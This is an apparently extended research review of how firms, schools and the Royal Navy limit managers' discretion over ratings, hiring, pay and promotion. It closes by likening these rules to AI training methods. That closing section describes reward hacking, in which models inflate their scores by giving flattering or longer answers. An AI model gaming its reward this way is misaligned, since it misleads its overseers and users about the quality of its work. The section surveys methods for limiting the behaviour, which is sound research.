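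These patterns may not reflect cause and effect. A committee that thinks poorly of a supervisor may both overrule her ratings and give her a low one, without the first causing the second. The largest penalty in the table, for supervisors who submitted ratings only for their top performers, is based on roughly 30 cases, or about 6 percent of the 471 supervisor-years with data on this behavior. Supervisors whose ratings the committee had cut substantially were about half as likely to have them cut again the next year, but some of that drop would occur by chance after an unusually bad year.

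The larger problem is that supervisors can differentiate without being accurate. If Ruth gave Anders a 5 and Carlos a 2 by tossing a coin, she would look as skilled by this measure as a supervisor who had watched them carefully all year. Grabner and colleagues reply that unskilled supervisors cannot easily imitate skilled ones, because they want to avoid the confrontations that low ratings cause. They also cite Künneke's finding that supervisors who differentiate more do more to improve their subordinates' performance. Still, supervisors who discover that differentiation leads to promotion have a reason to give different ratings to people they see as performing equally well.

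This firm also had a forced distribution in its written guidelines. Several managers told the researchers that nobody enforced it and that committees used it only as advice, because they thought a strict curve would be unfair to some employees. Anyone who classified the firm by its documents would have attributed good or bad results to a rule that was hardly applied.

### Supervisors who defend their own employees

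In many firms, supervisors sit on the committee that reviews the ratings they propose. Bol, de Aguiar and Lill (2019), in *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings*, find that supervisors use their place on these committees strategically. The firm wants consistent ratings, while each supervisor also wants changes that benefit his or her own team. Supervisors' incentives helped predict which employees gained and lost in the review. Bol and colleagues therefore warn firms not to overestimate the accuracy of calibrated ratings, especially when promotions depend on them.

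An online summary of research on calibration, *why do performance evaluations become biased*, reports that influential supervisors were better at preventing cuts to the ratings they gave. So were supervisors in informal alliances, such as those from the same functional area. Committees generally changed more ratings when members knew more about each other's employees, but this effect was weaker for ratings given by influential supervisors. Members may have kept quiet about what they knew of a powerful colleague's team.

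Suppose the committee must lower a department's average rating. Two supervisors, Omar and Ruth, rate the employees there. Omar has been at the utility for twenty years and has two friends on the committee, while Ruth joined last spring. If nobody challenges Omar's ratings, most of the cuts will fall on Anders, Bea and Carlos, who work for Ruth. The department will then have the average the utility wanted, but the cuts will have depended on the supervisors' influence rather than on their employees' work.

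Committees seem to move some lobbying from employees to supervisors rather than remove it. We don't know how much they remove, because these studies did not measure how often employees tried to influence their supervisors before and after a firm introduced a committee. Carlos would still have good reason to flatter Ruth if the committee accepted three-quarters of the ratings it received, as the multinational's committees did. He would also have a new reason to seek a transfer to Omar's team. Supervisors may propose high ratings because they expect to bargain, as they may have in Patterson's experiment.

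A committee's membership probably affects how much supervisors lobby it. The partners in the study by Grabner and colleagues also decided the supervisors' pay and promotion, so a supervisor who exaggerated took a personal risk. A committee of only peers has less power to punish, and its members may need each other's support next year. The online summary recommends adding senior managers, training members in common standards, and having personnel staff watch for suspicious patterns in the changes. Senior managers are less likely to need favors from the supervisors, but they know less about the employees, so they might defer to whoever argues best.

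### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring records, unlike ratings, include an outcome that the manager does not decide. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online questionnaire to test applicants for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. The test covered technical skills, personality, reasoning and situations at work. Of the applicants, 48 percent scored green, meaning high potential, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred.

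The main measure of success was how long new employees stayed. This mattered a great deal to the firms because half of those who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. Employees stayed about 25 percent longer when managers had the test scores, so the scores were informative and at least some managers used them.

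A manager who hires a yellow applicant over a green one may have learned something in the interview that the test missed, or may simply like the applicant. Hoffman and colleagues describe the value that a manager places on an applicant as

value = (1 − k) × quality + k × personal appeal

where k is the manager's bias. Personal appeal can also stand for an honest mistake, such as too much confidence in an interview. Managers make more exceptions to the test both when they are better informed and when k is larger. But exceptions based on information lead to better employees, and exceptions based on bias lead to worse ones. If the managers who make many exceptions hire people who leave sooner, then bias or error must be at least part of the reason.

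The researchers count one exception each time a manager hires a worse-scoring applicant over a better-scoring one, then divide the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose three green applicants, two yellow and one red compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow applicant was hired over two greens, so there are two exceptions. The maximum is seven, which would result from hiring the red and a yellow, so the manager's exception rate is 2/7, or 29 percent. The average rate in the data was 22 percent.

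Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed about 6 percent less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. The test also helped less at locations where managers often overruled it. It lengthened stays by about 26 percent at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

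#### Could the exceptions have been right?

Some managers may have made exceptions because their green applicants were unusually weak. The researchers could check this when a firm passed over a better-scoring applicant one month and hired that person later. Green applicants passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicant, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12 percent longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4 percent longer, but that estimate is imprecise.

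Managers who made more exceptions did not appear to be accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Workers hired by these managers were slightly less productive, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The main weakness is that the records do not include job offers. If every green applicant turned down a job, hiring a yellow would look like an exception even though the manager had followed the test. But the results were similar when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where a manager is less likely to have run out of greens. Managers also chose how often to overrule the test, so those who made many exceptions may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see.

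These results do not show that a firm should hire strictly by the test. None of the firms required that, and some managers may have had useful information that a strict rule would ignore. A firm could limit the number of exceptions, or tell managers how long their earlier hires stayed. The jobs were also simple, with no teamwork, and most of the hiring managers never supervised the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues cite research by Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange in which managers' discretion over performance ratings proved valuable in a high-skilled service profession. CCP's *Supervisors and performance systems* (2017), a research brief that draws on the same work, suggests training supervisors to rate fairly and accurately while leaving them free to decide how to use the ratings.

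We also can't learn much about lobbying from the exceptions, because the records don't show whether applicants charmed their interviewers, and the same pattern would appear if managers merely trusted their instincts too much. The study supports limits on discretion in simple jobs whether or not anyone tries to influence the manager.

### A bank that gave up its scorecard

Some firms let managers decide how to combine several measures, hoping they will weight each one properly. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) followed such a plan for several years at an international retail bank they call Global Financial Services. The bank based bonuses on a balanced scorecard, a set of measures that includes financial results and others such as customer satisfaction. Supervisors decided how much each measure counted.

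According to a summary by the emeritus professor James R. Martin, the bank's supervisors ignored some measures in the scorecard, considered factors outside it, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. They gave the most weight to financial measures. Among the nonfinancial measures, they did not give more weight to those that better predicted the bank's financial results, although a manager who used discretion well might be expected to do so.

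Employees complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually replaced the scorecard with commissions based on revenue. The complaints do not prove that supervisors had favorites. If Ruth counted closed complaints in spring and customer praise in autumn, Carlos might suspect that she had changed the standard to help Bea, even if she had honestly changed her mind. A formula prevents this suspicion because employees know in advance what counts, though it can distort their work, as it did at Sears. The switch shows that the scorecard had become unpopular, but not that commissions led to better work.

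### What happens when managers differentiate more

Firms that use forced distributions hope that larger differences between ratings will make people work harder. Kampkötter and Sliwka (2017), in *More Dispersion, Higher Bonuses*, tested part of this idea with several years of bonus data from most of Germany's larger banks. They compared each department with itself over time to see whether larger differences between employees' bonuses in one year led to higher bonuses in the next. They used bonuses to measure performance because nearly all such banks pay higher bonuses when a unit does well financially.

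Bonuses in the following year were an estimated 31 percent higher when a department moved from the lowest fifth of differentiation to the highest. The association was stronger under supervisors with more subordinates. Across job areas, it was strongest in retail banking and in jobs tied to capital markets, where a separate survey indicated that banks had more objective information about performance. It was much weaker or reversed at the lowest levels of the hierarchy.

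These supervisors chose how much to differentiate, so the result does not directly show what a forced distribution would do. Comparing a department with itself removes only the lasting differences between departments, so a temporary boom could also produce more differentiation in one year and larger bonuses in the next. The reversal at the lowest levels is a reason not to apply one rule to a whole company. Kampkötter and Sliwka's theory predicts that differentiation can do harm where employees need to cooperate, though they describe the reversal as surprising.

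#### Why more money may not create larger differences

Their model also explains why a firm cannot always strengthen incentives by attaching more money to ratings. A supervisor in the model wants ratings to be accurate but also wants employees to earn similar amounts. The share of an observed difference in performance that she passes on in her ratings is

share = reliability ÷ (1 + b² × E/A)

where reliability is the fraction of the observed variation that reflects ability rather than luck, b is the pay for each rating point, and E and A are how much she cares about equality and accuracy.

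Suppose Ruth sees Anders perform 10 points better than Bea, luck accounts for half the variation, and Ruth cares about equality as much as accuracy. With b = 1, she passes on a quarter of the difference (0.5 ÷ 2) in her ratings, so Anders gets a rating 2.5 points higher and 2.5 units more pay. If the utility doubles b to 2, she passes on only a tenth, so Anders gets a rating one point higher and 2 units more pay, less than before. A forced distribution with fixed bonuses would prevent Ruth from offsetting the increase in b, but also from allowing for luck.

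#### Bunched ratings and generous ratings

A forced distribution reduces both centrality (bunching ratings together) and leniency, and company records suggest that these biases have different effects. Bol (2011), in *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, found that employees improved less when their managers bunched ratings together, but that more lenient ratings were followed by better performance. Bol suggests that generous ratings motivate employees because they seem fairer, which agrees with the experiment by Marchegiani and colleagues. A forced distribution may therefore help performance by spreading ratings out but hurt it by making them harsher.

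Managers in Bol's study were more biased when information was harder to gather and when they had strong relationships with their employees. A forced distribution addresses neither cause. Under one such system, supervisors still gave higher ratings to subordinates they had known longer and lower ratings to those further from them in age, according to the American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications*. The rule did not prevent ratings from rising with familiarity, though employees who have worked for the same supervisor for years may really be better at their jobs.

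### Dismissing the lowest-ranked employees

Some firms use forced rankings to decide whom to dismiss. Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith (2005) simulated companies that repeatedly replaced their lowest-ranked employees and found that the improvement in the workforce shrank over time.

A simpler invented case shows why. Suppose employees' ability follows a bell curve, and a firm can rank them perfectly. Every year it dismisses the lowest 10 percent and replaces them with people who are, on average, as able as its original workforce. Nobody else leaves. In units of one standard deviation of the original ability, the average develops as follows:

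| Year | Average ability above the starting level | Gain during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The first round removes the weakest people the firm has accumulated. Later rounds remove people who have already survived several rankings, along with the weaker recent hires. By the tenth year, some of the employees the firm dismisses are better than the average replacement. The firm still pays for the same number of dismissals, searches and training courses each year, but the benefit has fallen by more than three-quarters.

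Real firms cannot rank people perfectly, so their gains would be smaller from the start. The calculation also leaves out lobbying, sabotage and reluctance to help colleagues, all of which could get worse when ranking last means losing a job. But it also leaves out any extra effort from people trying to avoid last place.

#### General Electric, Microsoft and Yahoo

General Electric's chief executive Jack Welch did more than anyone to make forced rankings famous. Kampkötter and Sliwka quote him as saying that the company "spent over a decade building a performance culture with candid feedback at every level". If he was right, General Electric changed much more than its rating scale, so we cannot tell from its results in those years what the 20/70/10 split contributed.

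Microsoft dropped its forced ranking in 2013, the same year that Yahoo introduced one. Aguinis and Burgi-Tian list Microsoft and Deloitte among many companies that have abandoned performance reviews and ratings, and question whether that was a good idea, in *Performance Reviews are Dead, Long Live Performance Management!* (2022). These decisions show what executives believed at the time. To measure the effects of the rankings, we would also need to know how Microsoft would have performed if it had kept its system, and how Yahoo would have performed if it had never introduced one.

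Comparing the two companies would not help much, because a firm often changes its rating system when something else is going wrong. A struggling company may introduce forced rankings to find people to dismiss, and its later decline would make the rankings look harmful. A company whose employees compete too much may abolish them, and new leadership might explain more of its recovery. The age of the system also matters. A firm that drops its rankings after ten years may do so because they never worked, or because it has already dismissed most of the people it wanted to find.

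## Evidence from seniority rules and compressed pay scales

A seniority rule replaces a manager's judgment for the decisions it covers, whereas forced distributions and calibration committees only limit it. One way to study the rule's effects is to look at employers that dropped it, as many Wisconsin school districts did after 2011. Another is to compare promotions within the eighteenth-century British navy, which left one promotion in an officer's career to judgment and made most of the later ones by seniority. The evidence on compressed pay comes mainly from universities whose salaries became public and from employers that gave up standard wage rates. These studies measure pay, performance, and who gets or keeps a job. Almost none of them measures lobbying, even though the main theoretical argument for rigid rules is that they reduce it.

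### Wisconsin's schools drop the salary schedule

Most American school districts pay teachers by a schedule that raises salaries with each year of service and with higher degrees, so two teachers with the same service and degree earn the same however well they teach. Wisconsin's districts negotiated these schedules with the teachers' unions until 2011, when the state legislature unexpectedly passed Act 10. The law limited negotiations to base pay, which left districts free to set each teacher's salary without the union's consent.

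Act 10 also made teachers contribute about 6 percent of their salaries to their pensions and made it harder for unions to operate. To separate the effect of flexible pay from these other changes, Biasi (2021), in *The Labor Market for Teachers under Different Pay Schemes*, used the expiration dates of the old union agreements. Each agreement stayed in force for its full two years, and districts had negotiated on different schedules since long before the law, so some could change their pay earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their schools. The pension contributions started everywhere in 2012, so any effect they had should appear in all districts at once, whereas an effect of flexible pay should appear in each district only after its own agreement expired.

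The expiry dates determined when a district could change its pay, but each district decided whether to do so. In *Wisconsin's Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets*, Biasi (2023) describes classifying districts by their 2015 employee handbooks. About half still had a salary schedule and mentioned no bonuses. The rest had no schedule, and many stated that they would set individual pay as they saw fit. She compared how the two groups changed after their agreements expired.

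In an earlier working paper, *The Labor Market for Teachers Under Different Pay Schemes* (2018), Biasi tested whether districts that chose flexible pay were already improving. She found that they and the other districts had followed parallel trends before the law. She also estimated that unobserved differences would explain at most 7 percent of the main effect. The estimate depends on an assumption about how unobserved differences relate to observed ones, so it makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

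Biasi measured teaching by value-added, a teacher's contribution to the growth of students' test scores. Wisconsin's records show which grade a teacher taught but not which class, so she estimated individual contributions from how a grade's scores changed as teachers came and went. She tested this method on New York City data, which do identify classrooms, and found it less precise than the usual method but not biased.

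In 2010 a teacher with a master's degree and four years of experience earned about $47,000 in Appleton and $45,800 in neighboring Oshkosh. Appleton then dropped its salary schedule, and a teacher like this could earn from $44,000 to $68,000. Oshkosh kept its schedule and paid between $39,000 and $43,000. Ten teachers moved from Oshkosh to Appleton in the four years after the law, compared with four in the four years before it. All ten had above-median value-added, and their pay rose by an average of $6,500. The five teachers who moved the other way were all below the median, and none got a significant raise.

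Across the state, too, teachers with higher value-added in flexible-pay districts began to earn more than colleagues with the same length of service and degrees. The districts did not calculate value-added, so they must have rewarded something else correlated with it. Biasi suggested in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Performance pay* (2021) that administrators look for certain characteristics in teachers and are good at identifying talent. By contrast, the hiring managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues did worse when they overruled a test. Those managers had only an application and an interview to go on, whereas a principal can watch a teacher for years.

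### Better teachers and more effort

Flexible pay could improve a district's teaching by changing who works there or by getting the same people to teach better. To isolate the first effect, Biasi used each teacher's value-added measured before the law. Because each teacher's score is fixed, a district's average can change only when teachers arrive or leave.

After the law, moves between districts more than doubled, and the share of teachers leaving Wisconsin's public schools each year rose from 5 to 9 percent. Teachers who moved to flexible-pay districts after an agreement expired were more than a standard deviation more effective than those who had moved to the same districts earlier. Teachers who left the profession from flexible-pay districts were far less effective than those who left from seniority-pay districts. But few teachers moved or quit in any one year, and Biasi estimates the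 total gain from these changes at 4 percent of a standard deviation of teacher effectiveness, relative to seniority-pay districts.

To estimate the second effect, on effort, she let each teacher's value-added differ before and after the law. Among teachers who stayed, value-added rose in flexible-pay districts relative to seniority-pay districts. The working paper found a total gain of 0.11 standard deviations, with about 60 percent from changes in who taught and 40 percent from effort. This split is approximate because the later estimate of the gain from changes in who taught is somewhat smaller. Students' test scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations over five years.

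Nobody observed the teachers' effort directly. Because the data do not separate classrooms, a teacher might appear to improve when a better colleague arrives in the same grade. Teachers might also have concentrated on tested material, but this is less likely than in the Pakistani schools Andrabi and Brown studied, because the districts did not tie pay to test scores.

The figures also overstate Wisconsin's overall gain. When a good teacher moves from Oshkosh to Appleton, Appleton's average rises and Oshkosh's falls, and a comparison of the two districts counts both changes. If Appleton gained 0.05 and Oshkosh lost 0.05, the measured effect would be 0.10, even though the average student across the two districts would have no better a teacher. Biasi simulated a system in which every district paid for quality and found a much smaller improvement in the workforce. Teachers would have less reason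 to move, so the only gain would come from less effective teachers leaving the profession. The simulation leaves out extra effort and changes in who becomes a teacher, both of which could increase the statewide gain.

Flexible pay lowered gross salaries by 7.5 percent for teachers already eligible to retire, whom the schedules had paid best. The share of eligible teachers who retired each year rose from 15 to 34 percent. Biasi attributes a little over half of this increase to the fall in their gross salaries and future pensions, and the rest to the new pension contributions that teachers in every district had to pay.

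### Teachers who ask for more money

Under a salary schedule, individual teachers cannot negotiate their pay. In *Flexible Wages, Bargaining, and the Gender Gap*, Biasi and Sarsons (2022) compared men and women with the same length of service and degrees who taught the same subject and grade in the same district. These men and women earned the same under the schedules, but the women began to earn less after the agreements expired and teachers could negotiate. The gap was small on average but larger among younger and less experienced teachers. If it lasted, a woman would lose a full year's pay over a 35-year career.

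Women had slightly higher value-added than men and were as likely to move to another district, so neither teaching quality nor mobility explained the gap. Some schools seemed especially keen to hire men, but this explained very little of it. In schools with a female principal and districts with a female superintendent, the gap was close to zero.

Biasi and Sarsons then surveyed all of Wisconsin's public school teachers about negotiating. Women were less likely to have negotiated their pay or to expect to do so. Women who had not negotiated were 31 percent more likely than men to say they felt uncomfortable doing it. Men and women negotiated equally often under a female superintendent, and the whole difference came from men being more willing to negotiate with a male superintendent. The researchers estimate that differences in bargaining could produce a pay gap of up to 12 percent, far larger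 than the actual gap they found.

Their results also qualify the finding that flexible-pay districts rewarded good teaching, because higher value-added raised men's pay after the reform but not women's. Perhaps principals recognized good teachers of both sexes but paid more only to those who asked. Or effective men may have asked for more because they knew they could get it elsewhere, in which case the link between pay and teaching is weaker evidence of the principals' judgment than it seems.

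#### Is bargaining an influence activity?

Bargaining fits the definition of influence activity because a teacher who negotiates is trying to change the employer's decision and cannot teach at the same time. Whether it does any harm depends on what the employer learns from it. Suppose Anders tells Ruth that the water company has offered him $4,000 more. She learns what it would cost to keep him, and the utility can decide whether he is worth it. But if Anders and Bea are equally good employees, and Anders just asks for a raise while Bea does not, Ruth learns only that he is willing to ask, and paying him more moves money between them.

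Wisconsin looks more like the second case. The women taught at least as well as the men and were no less likely to move, so the districts got no obvious benefit from paying the men more. By Milgrom and Roberts's account, a bad decision made because somebody pressed for it is an influence cost, even if the pressing took little time. Men also behaved differently under male superintendents, which suggests that influence depends on who is deciding. Similarly, the Chinese civil servants in the study by de Janvry and colleagues had more success with supervisors from their own county.

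In the research on seniority pay, the survey comes closest to measuring lobbying. It shows whether teachers negotiated, but not how long they spent on it or whether they flattered the principal beforehand. The value-added of teachers who stayed in flexible-pay districts rose, so if these activities took time away from teaching, the loss was probably smaller than the gain from better incentives, at least in what the tests measure.

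Unions and districts had also bargained over each pay schedule under the old system. Act 10 replaced these negotiations with conversations between individual teachers and administrators. Nobody has compared how many hours the two systems took.

### Officers with relatives at the Admiralty

Besides the evidence on pay from schools that drop a seniority schedule, the Royal Navy provides evidence on how well managers can use discretion over promotions when their own relatives are among the candidates. For *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu (2019) collected the fighting records of 5,848 British naval officers between 1690 and 1849. Their March 2020 revision analyzes 4,193 promotion decisions by 49 boards of the Admiralty, which ran the navy from London.

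An officer's most important promotion was to post-captain, which put him in command of a larger warship. The Admiralty made or confirmed these promotions at its discretion. Later promotions went strictly by seniority, so a man who became a post-captain young could expect to become an admiral if he lived long enough and kept getting ships.

#### Information against favoritism

An admiral who considers promoting a nephew probably knows him better than he knows other officers, and probably also likes him better. Voth and Xu model both effects. In their model, the admiral chooses the officer with the highest

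value = w × battle record + (1 − w) × average ability + favoritism

where w, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in battle records that reflects ability rather than luck. For relatives w is 1, because the admiral can tell the two apart. For everyone else w is lower and favoritism is zero.

In an invented example, officers' ability follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An admiral must choose between his nephew, whose ability he knows exactly, and a stranger with a battle record of 60. Half the variation in strangers' records is luck, so he estimates the stranger's ability at 55. Without favoritism, he promotes the nephew only if the nephew's ability is above 55. If he would give up 8 points of ability to promote a relative, he promotes the nephew if the nephew's ability is above 47.

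| Favoritism | Ability the nephew needs | Average ability of promoted nephews | Average ability of everyone promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 61.4 | 57.0 |
| 8 | 47 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| 15 | 40 | 52.9 | 53.2 |

If the admiral always had to promote the stranger, the average would be 55. Discretion therefore improves the navy in the first two rows and harms it in the third. In the second row, promoted nephews do better than promoted strangers even though the admiral sometimes promotes a nephew who is worse than the stranger. Evidence that officers with connections outperform others can therefore show that the admirals' information did more good than their favoritism did harm, but the admirals may still have had favorites.

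#### How the officers fought

Voth and Xu used family trees to identify officers with blood ties to either of the two top men, the First Lord of the Admiralty and the Admiral of the Fleet. They counted an officer as connected if no more than 16 steps in a family tree separated him from either man. That was close even by the standards of the British elite, and cutoffs between 14 and 20 steps gave similar results. Top officials changed often, usually because of politics in London, so the same officer could be connected one year and unconnected the next.

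A lieutenant or commander had about an 8 percent chance of becoming a post-captain in a given year. Each extra success or battle raised this by about 5 percentage points, and a connection raised it by about 7. Success helped connected officers more than unconnected ones, as the model predicts when admirals know their relatives better. Losing a ship also hurt connected officers more. Favoritism alone doesn't easily explain this, since an admiral who only wanted to help his family would have overlooked the loss.

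In the five years before promotion, connected and unconnected officers had similar records. Afterwards, connected officers had about 0.13 more captures, sinkings and battles a year, while the average for all officers in the comparison was 0.18. *Patronage and performance in the Age of Sail*, Voth and Xu's summary for general readers, gives much higher rates of 1.3 enemy ships a year for connected captains and 0.8 for others. These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's average, but the advantage of connected officers is more than half the overall average in the paper and more than half the other captains' rate in the summary.

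Better opportunities from their relatives may not fully explain why connected captains did better. Connected captains were about 10 percentage points more likely to have a ship in any year after promotion, but they also did better when Voth and Xu compared only captains who had ships, and when they compared captains of the same ship. The advantage remained after the relative had left office, and it also appeared in single-ship actions, which were mostly chance meetings at sea that nobody in London could arrange. British ships won 115 of the 172 such actions in the data, or 67 percent. Connected captains won 87 percent of theirs, mainly because only 3 percent of their fights were inconclusive, compared with 24 percent overall.

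Naval families may also have raised better fighters, regardless of what the admirals knew about them. Voth and Xu (2025) found in a separate paper, *Legacy on Deck*, that the sons of navy officers captured a third more enemy ships than other officers. To test whether admirals chose well among their relatives, the patronage study compared officers promoted by a relative with officers whom a relative passed over and an unrelated board later promoted. The two groups had similar records beforehand, but those promoted by relatives went on to fight better. Family background cannot easily explain this difference, because both groups had the same kind of connection.

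#### Boards that favored their relatives

Boards differed widely from these averages. For each of the 49 boards, Voth and Xu estimated how much a fighting record and a family tie each improved an officer's chance of promotion. Boards that gave more weight to family generally gave less to merit. Connected officers did especially well after promotion by a board that rewarded merit, but worse after promotion by one that favored relatives. War seems to have made boards more careful. When Britain was fighting a major war, they promoted more by merit, and the connected officers they chose did better.

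The 49 boards averaged only about 86 promotions each, and connected officers received a minority of them, so the estimate for any single board is uncertain. The pattern across all the boards is more reliable. The difficulty for an employer is that nobody could have known in advance which boards would choose well. Discretion helped the navy on average because most admirals cared about winning battles, and a firm whose managers have less at stake might be worse off with discretion.

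#### What seniority did and did not settle

In the Royal Navy, promotion after post-captain went by seniority, so an officer who reached that rank a few years early could stay ahead for the rest of his career. Monash University's *The Royal Navy and the Examination for Lieutenant* explains that young officers therefore had to build relationships with senior officers and win their recognition early. The median lieutenant waited over a decade to become a post-captain. Horatio Nelson, whose uncle ran the board in charge of most naval spending, waited two years and one month. Seniority probably reduced lobbying over later promotions, but it made the one discretionary promotion, to post-captain, more valuable and gave lieutenants more reason to lobby for it.

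Seniority determined only an officer's rank. The Admiralty still decided who got a ship, and officers without one lived on half pay. It could also promote an old captain to admiral without giving him a fleet, which made room for a younger man. This discretion let the navy avoid some of the bad appointments that seniority alone would have produced, but it also gave officers a reason to lobby throughout their careers.

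Connections could override even the navy's formal requirements. A candidate for lieutenant had to be at least twenty, have served six years in the navy and pass an oral examination by three captains. When Nelson took the examination in 1777, his uncle was one of the examiners. Nelson was eighteen and had spent one of his years at sea on a merchant ship.

Captains kept trying under the seniority rule because they had other incentives. A captain and his crew received prize money for capturing enemy ships, and a captain who lost his ship faced a court martial. The navy even executed an admiral, John Byng, for failing in his orders at Menorca. In a firm where nothing else rewarded effort, a seniority rule might have made people stop trying. The gas utility could not offer Carlos incentives nearly as strong as the navy's, so his effort would probably fall more under such a rule.

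Voth and Xu did not measure how much officers lobbied. They counted only family ties that existed from birth and left out ties through marriage, because an officer could form those himself. This makes the comparison between officers cleaner, but it excludes the connections that an ambitious lieutenant would have worked for. Since every post-captain was under the same seniority rule, the study also cannot show how they would have fought or lobbied without it.

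### Pay compression after salaries become public

Employers can compress pay without adopting any rule to do so. Obloj and Zenger (2022), in *The influence of pay transparency*, studied about 100,000 academics at American public universities between 1997 and 2017. Their salaries had long been public records, but few people looked them up until newspapers and other organizations put them on searchable websites. The Sacramento Bee's database of University of California salaries got 6 million hits in its first two months. Because such websites appeared in different years (2007 in West Virginia, 2008 in New York and California, and 2009 in Texas), Obloj and Zenger could compare universities where salaries were already easy to look up with those where they were not.

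After the websites appeared, the variance of pay within departments and institutions fell by nearly 20 percent. The gap between men and women with similar records narrowed by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the method. Pay also became less closely tied to articles, books, grants, patents and awards. This link weakened by about 40 percent, according to Quartz's *How would you feel if your co-workers knew exactly how much you earned?*

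Pay also became more consistent. Obloj and Zenger predicted what each academic should earn given their record, rank and field, and the variance of the gap between actual and predicted pay fell by 11 percent. To see how both changes can happen together, suppose an extra article used to add $2,000 a year to the pay of favored professors and nothing to the pay of others, for an average of $1,000. If everyone now gets $600, the reward is smaller on average but more even.

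The theory of influence is one explanation. Once Bea can look up Anders's salary, any difference in their pay gives her a reason to complain, and Ruth can avoid the argument by paying them nearly the same. Obloj and Zenger cite a model by Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson in which transparency compresses pay through bargaining, because an employer who gives one person a raise can expect others to ask for it too. Universities may also have feared that morale would suffer, as Breza and colleagues found it did when workers could not see why coworkers earned more. Records of complaints or requests for raises might distinguish these explanations, but the study uses only data on pay and performance.

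Zenger told Canadian HR Reporter that public salaries make it harder to pay for teamwork and other things that are difficult to observe. The afternoons Anders spends teaching Carlos are an example. Transparency may therefore push managers to reward what they can document, as a calibration committee does.

Gutierrez, Obloj and Zenger followed nearly 20,000 academics at 116 institutions, and the Strategic Management Society's *Pay transparency doesn't lower productivity* (2025) reports that average research productivity barely changed. Academics who learned that they earned more than their record justified produced 5 to 13 percent more, depending on the measure. Those who learned that they earned less produced slightly less, with the largest drop among tenured full professors and almost none among assistant professors, who had less job security. Academics also worked harder when they learned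 that a promotion would bring a large raise, as health workers in Sierra Leone did where promotion depended on performance.

These responses came from learning about pay, and they may fade as universities adjust salaries, so we can't infer from them how a permanently weaker link between pay and performance affects effort. The data also leave out teaching and service, where academics could cut back without publishing less. And professors have reasons to publish besides their salaries, such as reputation and offers from other universities, so compressed pay might reduce effort more in jobs without those incentives.

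#### Helping colleagues

Narrower pay gaps could also make employees more willing to help each other, as Lazear's theory predicts. *Incentives for Helping on the Job* (Drago and Garvey, 1998) examined this using survey data from Australian workplaces. Where promotion incentives were stronger, employees were absent less often but also less willing to help colleagues, for example by lending them tools and equipment. This is consistent with the laboratory finding by Loberg and colleagues that a forced distribution speeds up people who work alone and slows down teams.

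The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments because workplaces with strong promotion incentives may differ from others in ways that also affect cooperation. But it comes from real jobs, where colleagues have to get along for years. Anders can try to get ahead of Bea by refusing to lend her a tool or by lobbying the boss, and compressing pay might make him more willing to lend the tool without much affecting his lobbying.

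### Employers that gave up standard wage rates

In Wisconsin, managers used their new discretion to pay some teachers more. American employers of blue-collar workers had gained similar discretion a generation earlier, with a different result. Under a standard rate, a worker's pay depends predictably on job title and often on years of service. *Wage Stagnation and the Decline of Standardized Pay Rates, 1974–1991* (Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2023) uses records of pay by occupation within individual establishments to show that many employers replaced standard rates with managers' discretion in the 1970s and 1980s.

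Wages then fell most for the lowest-paid workers in a job and in establishments that had paid more than the market rate. The standard rates had apparently protected people whom managers would otherwise have paid less. Similarly, older teachers in Wisconsin lost money when the schedule no longer set their pay.

This is hard to explain if discretion mainly lets employees talk managers into higher pay, because that should have raised wages or at least slowed their fall. Employees could still have lobbied over how managers divided a smaller total, as Carlos might if Ruth's pool shrank from $9,000 to $8,000. But employers seem to have gained mainly by paying less, which would have given them a reason to drop standard rates whether or not their workers lobbied.

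The timing is also consistent with other explanations. Unions were losing power in the same years, and a weaker union might have allowed an employer both to cut wages and to abandon standard rates. An employer in financial trouble might also do both at once. Massenkoff and Wilmers place the change within a broader decline in workers' bargaining power. The American Economic Association notes that productivity kept growing while blue-collar pay stagnated, but that growth was economy-wide. It does not show whether workers in the establishments that gave managers discretion became more productive or spent more time trying to please their managers.

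## Comparable rules in AI training and the tests of them

Training on ratings can raise a model's scores without improving its answers, for example by making them more flattering or just longer. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they have tried several ways to limit it. They present these as engineering methods, so matching them to workplace rules is an interpretation:

| Workplace rule | Nearest training practice |
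|---|---|
| Forced distribution | Scoring each answer relative to other answers to the same request |
| Calibration committee | Combining the scores of several graders |
| Pay compression | Limiting how much a high score can pay |
| Hidden evaluator | Drawing the grader or the criteria at random |
| Seniority rule | Giving no reward for a quality that graders dispute |

Most of the experiments trained models with fewer than ten billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial models have. But researchers can repeat the same training with and without a rule, which employers can rarely do.

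### Scoring answers against each other

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm. For each request, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. A grader scores them, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. An answer's advantage depends on how it compares with the others in its group, as an employee's rating does under a forced distribution.

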